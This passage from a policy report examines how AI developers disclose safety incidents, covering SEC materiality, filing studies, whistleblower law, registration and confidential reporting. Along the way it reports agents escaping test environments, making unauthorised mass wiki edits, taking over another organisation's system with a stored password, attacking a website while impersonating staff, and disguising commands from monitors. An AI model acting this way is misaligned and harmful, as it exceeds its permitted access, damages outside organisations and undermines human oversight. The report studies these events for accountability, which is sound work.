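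It is also hard to argue that the posts demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The best argument would be that agents had learned to coordinate outside the channels their developer was watching, which could matter a great deal if they were doing something more dangerous than answering research questions. A cautious company might have reported the incident for that reason, but a decision not to report it would have been easy to defend.

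The EU code doesn't clearly apply either, since there was no obvious security breach and no serious harm. The Next Web noted that OpenAI was therefore partly right to say that no clear standard existed for reporting misalignment, even though the company had signed a code with reporting deadlines.

Nevertheless, OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the incident, as the Commission later confirmed. OpenAI may have decided that the code applied after all, or it may have reported voluntarily. Outsiders cannot judge whether the report was prompt without knowing its date. Under the code's 15-day deadline, it would have been due by 7 July if OpenAI knew of the incident by 22 June, or around the end of August if the company learned of it in the middle of that month.

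The agencies' definition of a control incident probably covers the wiki incident. Without being told to, the agents broke a limit that OpenAI had set, and their thousands of edits to another organisation's website seem significant enough to qualify. Under the agencies' practices, OpenAI would have had to consider separately whether to tell the site's operators, the government and the public. The man who hosted the site said OpenAI had still not contacted him several days after it publicly confirmed the incident.

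## What companies must tell investors about AI failures

Incident reports under the state laws go to officials and stay confidential, so investors can't use them. Securities law exists to inform investors, but it requires a company to disclose an AI failure only in certain circumstances, and usually only if the failure could affect the value of its shares.

### Materiality and half-truths

Publicly traded US companies must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and much of what they must report depends on whether it is material. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains the test, which comes from two Supreme Court cases. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh its probability against its magnitude.

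Suppose Larch, the invented developer, is listed and worth $100 billion. If its model's emails to a supplier create a 2% chance of losing contracts worth $5 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, or 0.1% of Larch's value, and few investors would care. If they create a 20% chance of losing $20 billion, the expected loss is $4 billion, or 4%, and most investors would care. The law sets no fixed percentage at which an expected loss becomes material. The same $100 million would be a tenth of the value of a $1 billion company, so an incident that is material at a small developer can be immaterial at a large one. Harm to the supplier is material only if it matters to Larch's investors.

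US law does not require a company to publish every material fact as soon as it learns of it. The company must disclose a material fact if an SEC form requires it, if the company is trading its own shares, or if leaving the fact out would make something it has already said misleading. SEC Rule 10b-5 bans such half-truths. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that pure silence does not violate the ban on half-truths, because there is no statement for the omission to make misleading.

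In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, reasoning that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as merely possible when it has already come about. In 2018 Google had found a flaw in its Google+ social network that had exposed users' private data. Alphabet then told investors in quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed, and the flaw became public only when a newspaper reported it that October. Larch might have the same problem if, after finding the emails, it warned that its models "could" contact outsiders, but it might not if it had never mentioned the subject.

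### Four business days from the company's own judgement

Listed companies file an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and notices of significant events (Form 8-K). Since 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K has required a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. No such deadline exists for AI failures. *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (Pomerantz Monitor, 2026), published by a law firm that represents shareholders, notes that the SEC has not adopted specific AI disclosure rules.

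The company controls when it makes that judgement. If Larch found the emails on 14 April and judged them material on Monday 20 April, its report would be due on Friday 24 April. If its lawyers debated the question until Monday 18 May, the report would be due on 22 May, so Larch could report 38 days after finding the emails and still meet the deadline. The SEC says a company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but does not set a number of days. General Motors' recall deadline had a similar weakness.

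Item 1.05 also concerns threats to the company's own systems and data. If a developer's model breaks into another listed company's systems, the victim has to consider filing a report, although the developer may know far more about what happened.

### 307 incidents in the filings of 21 companies

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how often publicly known AI incidents appear in companies' filings. They started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to July 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. They removed those they could not link to a US-listed company, including 243 that involved private companies and 398 that named only individuals or unspecified actors. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, including 86 at Alphabet, 81 at Meta, 36 at Tesla and 35 at Microsoft.

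For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and event filings for the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found. They set their main categories and measures in advance.

| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
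| General warnings about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Investors could therefore trace at most seven incidents in the filings. That number is uncertain because a second person independently classified the three legal cases and disagreed with the original classification of each. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found nothing they had missed. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7.2%. Even then, investors could have traced only about 29 of the 307 incidents, or 9%.

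The seven cases mostly involved large costs or formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property website, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors had three cases, one of which involved a $478 million restructuring of its self-driving car unit, Cruise. The others were legal matters at Meta and Tesla. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI, were among the seven.

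Companies disclosed none of the 58 incidents in which they had developed the AI system but not deployed it. This could matter for frontier developers, which sell models for others to use. But companies disclosed under 3% of the remaining incidents. At that rate, 58 incidents would produce only one or two disclosures, so finding none could easily be chance. There were also too few disclosures to show whether companies report severe incidents more often than mild ones.

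Disclosure was slow as well as rare. Only three of the seven cases remained when the researchers shortened the search period to six months, and extending it to two years added no more cases.

The gap does not prove that any company broke the rules. Many of the incidents were probably immaterial, and in 22 of them the company had only hosted someone else's content or had no clear role. Companies may also have discussed incidents on earnings calls or in press releases, which the researchers did not search. The study measures how much investors would learn about AI failures from filings alone. Every incident in the database was already public, so the gap is not evidence of bad-news hoarding. The failures that matter most for that hypothesis are known only inside a company, and the study cannot detect them.

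### More warnings about risk

Companies have written much more about AI risk in general. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many mentions were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. The Pomerantz Monitor reported that nearly three quarters of S&P 500 companies had flagged AI as a material risk by August 2025.

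Chincholikar and Chawla found no matching increase in the disclosure of actual incidents, although seven cases are too few to show any but a dramatic trend. The general warnings were often a poor match for what had gone wrong. Only 84 of the 278 covered both the technology and the type of harm involved. For example, a company whose chatbot had defamed someone might have warned about chatbots or misinformation, but not about chatbots producing misinformation.

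According to The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of company directors, cybersecurity disclosure began mainly with incidents and broadened later. AI disclosure seems to have developed in the opposite order, starting with broad warnings. More warnings could still lead to more specific disclosure, because an undisclosed incident might make any of them misleading. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) links the growth in AI disclosures to future lawsuits.

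### What Anthropic told its investors

Before selling shares to the public, a US company must publish a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Investors who buy those shares can sue the company over a material error or a missing fact that the law required it to include, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. A developer about to list therefore has a strong legal reason to disclose bad news it already knows, and that reason may outweigh the temptation to protect the offer price.

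Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and published the S-1 on 26 October. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words in its risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

The most relevant passages concern things that had already happened. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that Anthropic described:

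- four models that escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours
- an early model that used a stored password to take control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data
- a pause of more than a month in training its next base model, while it improved its protection against theft
- the Federal Trade Commission's October demand for documents.

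The escapes that Almazora calls "previously undisclosed" closely match the four break-ins that Anthropic had publicly reported in July and September. The filing probably did not reveal new incidents, though it may have added detail. Anthropic also said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight.

The wording of the warnings suggests that Anthropic's lawyers had half-truths in mind. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which is an admission about the past as well as a warning.

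Critics still found the filing too reassuring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary business problems. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing said little about the risks to people other than investors. This narrow focus largely follows from materiality, since the form is for people deciding whether to buy shares.

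On 25 October, the day before it released its S-1, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got around a paywall and collected public voter counts for the US state of Georgia. Because of securities law, Anthropic may have wanted to publish known incidents before it sold shares, but it had been disclosing similar cases all month, so the timing could be a coincidence.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

xAI belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX now has the same basic reporting duties as Anthropic, but a safety finding is less likely to be material there because the company also launches rockets and runs satellites. If AI made up a tenth of its value, a finding that cut the value of the AI business by 5% would cost shareholders 0.5%. Investors in Alphabet and Meta are in a similar position.

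OpenAI is still a private company. Strauss and colleagues explain that private companies must obey the SEC's rules against fraud but do not have to file regular reports. A 2012 law, the JOBS Act, made it easier for large companies to stay private. Previously, a company had to start reporting when it reached 500 shareholders. The law raised that threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income. Employees paid in shares don't count, and a fund that pools money from many investors counts as one shareholder.

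### Testing the crash hypothesis on AI shares

Finance researchers have had to guess what managers knew from company accounts or the bets of short sellers. AI developers often publish when they detected an incident, which could allow a more direct test of the crash-risk hypothesis on a listed developer. For each month, researchers could add up the findings that the company had detected but not yet published, weighted by severity. If the hypothesis is right, a larger backlog should make a crash more likely. The test needs detection dates because share prices alone don't show whether managers hid the findings or had only just discovered them.

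Crashes at AI developers will be too rare for a quick answer. If 23% of companies have a crash week in a year, as Andreou and colleagues found for 2019, three listed developers would produce about seven crashes in a decade. Comparing the market's reactions to individual disclosures would be faster. Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move by 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market, and a typical disclosure lowers them by 2%. By the same calculation that gave about 325 disclosures for a large listed backer, researchers would then need only

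n = (2 × 3 ÷ 2)² = 9 disclosures.

The effect of delay is harder to isolate. If late disclosures cause share prices to fall 2 percentage points more than prompt ones do, researchers would need about 18 disclosures of each kind, matched for severity, to detect the difference.

They would need these data:

- the detection and publication dates of every finding, including those the company never announced
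- severity ratings by people who have not seen how the share price reacted
- daily returns, adjusted for movements in the market and in other AI shares
- a record of other company news on the same days.

The detection dates of unpublished findings will be the hardest to get. As at General Motors, they may emerge only through lawsuits or investigations.

Anthropic's price record is also very short. Its shares began trading on 19 November (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Someone who bought at the opening price had lost about 13% by the close, several times the 2% fall in the example. Anthropic will have only about six weekly returns for 2026, but the usual crash measures require at least 26. SpaceX may barely reach 26.

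### A proposal for AI incident reports to the SEC

Strauss and colleagues proposed in October 2025 that the SEC add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, modelled on the one for cybersecurity. They had collected 7,856 AI-related event filings made by 1,741 companies since November 2022 and found that most concerned business deals and financial results. An AI model rated 67% of the filings with enough text as positive and 18% as negative. Large technology companies made few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon and ten from Microsoft.

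The new item would apply when an AI system has a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance or financial results. The proposal's examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. Companies would also have to report each year who oversees AI, how they test and monitor their systems, and what they do when something goes wrong. SEC guidance would list changes for companies to examine, such as a rise in successful jailbreaks.

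The item would probably lead companies to disclose more cases like Zillow's, where an AI failure costs the company money. It would do less to make them disclose safety findings that have not yet affected the business. OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki without causing any obvious financial loss, and an alarming biology test result may cost a developer nothing if it stays secret. Strauss and colleagues avoid using a model's abilities as the trigger for disclosure because they want the rule to depend on effects that investors and courts already understand. If the SEC copied the cybersecurity item closely, the deadline would again run from the company's own judgement.

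They would also reverse the JOBS Act changes, count the investors behind pooled funds individually, and limit how much a company can raise privately before it has to report. These changes would matter more for OpenAI than the new item, which would not apply to it while it remains outside the SEC's reporting system.

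## Which measures make companies report earlier

Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. Almost nobody has tested a disclosure measure on AI developers, so the evidence comes mostly from studies of listed companies, drug trials, factories and aviation. Some of these studies count what companies disclosed, while others count share-price crashes, which are a weaker guide to disclosure.

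### Mandatory disclosure

A duty to publish takes the decision away from managers who would rather wait. If outsiders believe that companies obey the rule, they can also assume that a company that reports nothing has probably found no problems.

DeFond, Hung and colleagues (2015), in *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Affect Crash Risk?*, studied countries that made listed companies adopt common international accounting standards. Crash risk fell among companies outside finance. It fell most where investors had known little about a company and where the new standards changed local practice most, as the hoarding theory would predict. Financial companies showed no change on average. But the standards changed whole sets of accounts and did not set a deadline for disclosing any particular piece of bad news.

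A 2010 US law required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the government already published the same records elsewhere. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines that the law did not cover, and found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. So publicity can make companies safer even when the information isn't new. However, government inspectors wrote the citations and mine owners could not withhold them, whereas AI developers mostly write their own safety records.

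Reporting duties fail when the conditions that require a report are too narrow, or when the deadline runs from the company's own decision that there is a problem, as it did for General Motors' recalls. They also miss AI systems that no developer monitors. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The company that trained such a model would have no logs of the attack to report.

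A duty to report fits fairly well for models that developers run themselves, because there are few frontier developers, regulators know who they are, and the developers keep detailed records. The US government may soon add a federal channel. Hoefer reports that in October a White House task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to flag incidents to federal officials.

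### Liability

Shareholders can sue over hidden bad news, which gives managers a reason to publish it early. The best tests of this effect have produced conflicting results. They use legal changes that made it easier or harder to sue some companies but not others.

In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) examined three changes in companies' risk of being sued. Companies whose risk fell issued fewer earnings forecasts than comparable companies, and those whose risk rose issued more. The effect came mainly from forecasts of bad news.

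Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies disclosed more when derivative lawsuits, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf, became harder to bring. They studied laws that 23 US states adopted between 1989 and 2005. Under these laws, the shareholder must first ask the board to sue, and boards seldom agree. Once the laws applied, companies issued more forecasts and more voluntary notices of events, and wrote longer discussions of their results.

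The type of lawsuit may explain the conflict. Investors who bought shares at an inflated price sue over the silence, so an early warning is a good defence. Derivative lawsuits are more often about what the directors did, and a candid disclosure can supply evidence of that.

AI developers risk liability for an incident, which can discourage them from disclosing it, and liability for hiding it, which encourages disclosure. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

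### Detection by outsiders

A company gains little by hiding something that outsiders are likely to find. The best evidence comes from a US experiment that ran from 2005 to 2007, in which the securities regulator lifted some restrictions on short selling for about a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. It chose the companies arbitrarily, so the rest of the index is a good comparison.

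*Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) found that the chosen companies manipulated their earnings less during the experiment and returned to earlier levels of manipulation when it ended. They were also more likely to be caught for frauds that had begun before the experiment. *Short-Sale Constraints and Stock Price Crash Risk* (Deng, Gao and Kim, 2020) found that the risk of a crash in the chosen companies' stock prices also fell.

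The crash result is weaker evidence about hoarding than it looks. In Hong and Stein's model, crashes happen because pessimists cannot bet against a share, so easier short selling should reduce crashes even if managers hide nothing. Researchers have also reused this experiment to study many outcomes, and some will show an effect by chance. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues concluded in *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2023) that many published results from it may be false positives.

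Closer attention can also make managers hide more. Chen and Qu (2021), in *Standing in the Limelight*, measured expert attention by how often people looked up a company's filings on EDGAR. Among US companies from 2003 to 2015, more look-ups were associated with higher stock price crash risk and with fewer disclosures of bad news in managers' guidance. The association with crash risk held after controlling for Google searches and the number of filings, and it was stronger at companies that had missed analysts' expectations.

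Because experts might look up companies they already suspect, Chen and Qu used two natural experiments. When a 2011 rule required a group of companies to file accounts in a machine-readable format, their crash risk rose relative to other companies'. When events elsewhere distracted a company's large shareholders, its crash risk fell. These results fit poorly with Chen and Qu's finding that closely watched companies had more conservative accounts, which usually record bad news sooner. The study by Chang and colleagues also points the other way, since crash risk fell when companies first joined EDGAR.

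These results can be reconciled if attention makes bad news more damaging to admit and only sometimes makes discovery more likely. A short seller earns money by finding what a company has hidden, while someone who only reads its published filings may just make its managers nervous. If so, a developer under heavy press scrutiny would report an incident sooner only if outsiders could find it.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the testing company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents attacked the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, in search of answers that did not exist, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts, although no regulator required it. Neely attributes this to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish.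 He concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

Outsiders also have to know which company to ask. Volunteers who found agents' posts on public websites usually could not link the posts to a company. GovAI therefore recommends that governments require more reliable ways to trace an agent back to its developer.

### The outside review of the Hugging Face breach

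Outside researchers can't detect much inside a developer's own network unless the developer lets them in. The review of the Hugging Face breach is an example of this dependence, and its terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI set the dates that the reviewers could examine, and on 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. One, requested by OpenAI, was whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. They did not cover whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how far the security damage extended. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a broad description of its scope and terms. METR said that, apart from the redactions it mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

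METR had already set out what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR got some of this at OpenAI.

| Access METR wants | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
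| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

The unreleased model ran 95% of the agents, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted the model, and that even its own researchers could not use it. This is a reasonable precaution, but it meant that nobody outside the company could test how the model would behave in a similar situation.

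The amount of data changed what the reviewers concluded. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, which OpenAI had found with a simpler search for agents that used the message board. One reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, said their understanding of what the agents were trying to do shifted greatly with the fuller data. If the review had ended after the planned two days, its account would have been less accurate, even though nobody had misled the reviewers.

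METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. It also acknowledges that its reviewers worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Financial auditors face similar pressure when they want to keep a client, but the law requires listed companies to have an auditor.

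Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for inviting independent researchers but object that the company chose the investigators and decided what they saw. A legal right of access would solve much of this problem. GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes a separate government agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents.

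The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch an industry standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. 李's Chinese summary of that story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body would set norms for reporting incidents and accredit independent auditors. Accreditation could make reviews more consistent, but developers would still control the body that accredits their auditors.

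### Whistleblower protection and rewards

Employees often know about a finding long before outsiders can. Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who revealed alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed about 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the securities regulator 7%.

Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to reveal fraud. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a federal law lets whistleblowers share in what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The study measures who revealed each fraud but doesn't measure how much sooner it came out.

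California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not reward them. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law on frontier AI. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and report to their directors quarterly.

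These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents posting on a German wiki would not have been covered. A safety researcher might not have been either, because the posts posed no obvious risk of catastrophe. The law also doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that older whistleblower laws help little because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the federal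 proposals before it.

Company policies can remove some obstacles to reporting. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. But outsiders learn about a concern reported through an internal channel only if managers decide to act on it.

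A reward would have to be large to persuade someone with valuable shares to report a problem. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Suppose an AI researcher owns $2 million in shares and sees a 30% chance of losing them by speaking up, an expected loss of $600,000. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a reward of 30% would be at most $300,000 per violation. Rewards can also tempt people to wait until a problem has grown enough to bring a large penalty. A rule that protected employees' shares might therefore encourage earlier reporting more than a reward would.

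### Registering tests and reporting on a schedule

A company registers a test by publicly listing it and its main measure before knowing the result. If the company never publishes the result, outsiders can see that it is missing. Dye's model depends on outsiders being unsure whether a result exists, and registration removes that doubt.

Medicine has tried mandatory registration of studies on a large scale. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers did not have to register them, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Registration had made it harder to search through many outcomes and present the most favorable one as the trial's purpose. A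 drop this large is hard to attribute to chance, but some of it may have another cause, such as better standard care that left new treatments less room for improvement.

Companies and universities have complied less well with deadlines. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results to a public register within a year of finishing their main measurements. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due.

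| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported within a year | 1,722 | 41% |
| Reported late | 964 | 23% |
| Had not reported when the researchers checked | 1,523 | 36% |

The government could fine offenders more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, and organisations that ran many trials complied more often than those that ran few, perhaps because they had staff for the task. The list let three researchers name every offender with an ordinary computer program, which no outsider could do for AI safety evaluations.

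A register of evaluations could work similarly. Before testing a model, a developer would list the test, the main measure, the model version, the score that would cause concern and the expected publication date. Larch could then no longer test five versions and report only the best refusal rate.

AI tests, however, are easier to run in secret than drug trials. A trial needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee, any of whom could notice that it wasn't registered. A developer can run an automated test overnight and register it only if the score is good. Random checks of the developer's computing logs could deter this. Registration also can't cover unexpected findings, such as agents taking over a wiki, because nobody would have thought to register a test for them.

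Scheduled reports can include unexpected findings. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that regular reports save developers time and remove the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch. But if findings are spread evenly over time and a developer reports every six months, a finding is disclosed after three months on average, so urgent findings need a separate deadline. When a full incident report would interfere with repairs, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and the full report afterwards.

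### Confidential and protected reporting

Aviation deals with the fear of punishment by sending reports to an organisation that does not punish anyone. Since 1976, US pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes to NASA instead of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a private pilot describes reporting that he had clipped the corner of restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could cause a collision elsewhere.

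TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* compares this system with the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). An industry group that includes the chip maker NVIDIA announced SAFE in August 2026, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

| | Aviation | SAFE as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA | The industry group itself |
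| Identity of the reporter | NASA removes it and keeps no record | The group plans to remove it |
| Protection from penalties | The FAA waives fines for accidental violations reported within ten days | None |
| Exclusions | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders | None yet, because there is no protection |

The ten-day limit matters because it makes the protection reward speed as well as candour. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so aviation workers evidently trust the system. But this number doesn't measure how many mistakes go unreported, and flying has become safer for many reasons, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from confidential reports.

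Better evidence comes from companies that broke US environmental law. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for those that find and report their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, or if the agency had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. Protection therefore seems to work best when companies also fear being caught.

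AI developers have had a confidential channel of their own since 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. How they used the channel was unclear. It evidently did not prompt Anthropic's search for break-ins, which began only after OpenAI's public announcement in July 2026.

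Governments are considering protected channels for reporting. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's site, reports that the White House task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international incident-reporting pilot to help countries and companies share lessons from serious incidents more systematically, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

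A safe harbour that covered deliberate concealment would let a developer hide an incident for a year, report it the day before a newspaper published the story, and escape the penalty. Aviation's exclusions and reporting deadline guard against this.

Confidential reports may also never reach the public. GovAI wants developers to make plans to fix what went wrong, regulators to check that they have done so, and the whole industry to receive the lessons. Anonymity will be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation, where a pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands. Wei and Heim, who studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, treat the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as one of the main decisions in designing such a system for AI.

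### The incentive not to look

Requiring companies to disclose safety findings can give them a financial reason to investigate less. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) analysed this effect in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. For a given amount of information, customers are better off when disclosure is mandatory. But companies investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad results to themselves. This problem disappears if a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it knew of the danger, because ignorance then doesn't reduce what it owes.

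Suppose searching last year's logs would cost Larch $1 million, and it estimates a 20% chance of finding a serious incident. If it finds one, it can repair the fault and save $20 million, but publishing the incident would cost it $50 million in lawsuits and lost business.

| Rule | Larch's average gain from searching |
|---|---|
| Larch may keep the incident secret | 0.2 × $20m − $1m = $3m |
| Larch must publish | 0.2 × ($20m − $50m) − $1m = −$7m |
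| Larch must publish, but a safe harbour cuts the cost of publishing to $10m | 0.2 × ($20m − $10m) − $1m = $1m |
| Larch must publish, and pays a fine of $8m if it does not search | −$7m + $8m = $1m |

Detection by outsiders would also help. If exposure by an outsider would cost Larch $80 million, it should search whenever the chance that an existing incident would be exposed is above 7 ÷ (0.2 × 80), or about 44%.

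There is no proof that this has led any AI developer to avoid looking for safety problems. Anthropic found problems quickly in July, but that does not show why it had not searched before. Developers also have their own reasons to search, since misbehaving agents can damage their systems, as happened at OpenAI. But Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

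The most direct measure is to require a minimum amount of testing, like the minimum standard that Arnold and Llerena want for risk assessments. For incidents, a rule might give developers a week to search the transcripts of every hacking test for outside connections. Anthropic's much larger scan of its own transcripts suggests that this is feasible. A developer could still search badly, for example by using a weak model. An inspector could check the quality of the search by planting a few known incidents in the logs and counting how many the developer finds.

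Preserved logs make it riskier for a company not to look for safety problems, because someone else may look later. GovAI recommends that governments specify what data frontier developers must keep. Otherwise a developer that fears lawsuits might delete records early. The logs also need protection from AI agents. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained commands that agents had disguised as different ones. The disguises METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a developer should store its logs where its agents cannot alter them. Long storage also puts privacy at risk, since logs from public products include customers' conversations.

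GovAI also wants compulsory reports of near misses, and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Near misses are less embarrassing than accidents and much more common, so the number a company reports is some indication of how hard it is looking. According to The Decoder, a METR study of four developers, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. Suppose developers with similar models find six near misses a quarter on average, and these occur at random. The chance that an equally careful developer finds none in a given quarter is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, so a report of zero should prompt an inspection. This works only if regulators treat a high count as a sign of diligence, because developers will learn to define near misses narrowly if they are punished for reporting many.

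### Ranking the measures

The first list below ranks measures by the strength of the research evidence that they reduce the withholding of bad news, and the second ranks them by how well they suit frontier developers. Both rankings are judgements, and neighbouring measures could easily swap places.

| Measure | Evidence | Fit | Main reason for its fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and scheduled reports | 2 | 1 | Outsiders could see which tests are missing |
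| Whistleblower protection and rewards | 4 | 2 | Staff often hold the only evidence of internal incidents |
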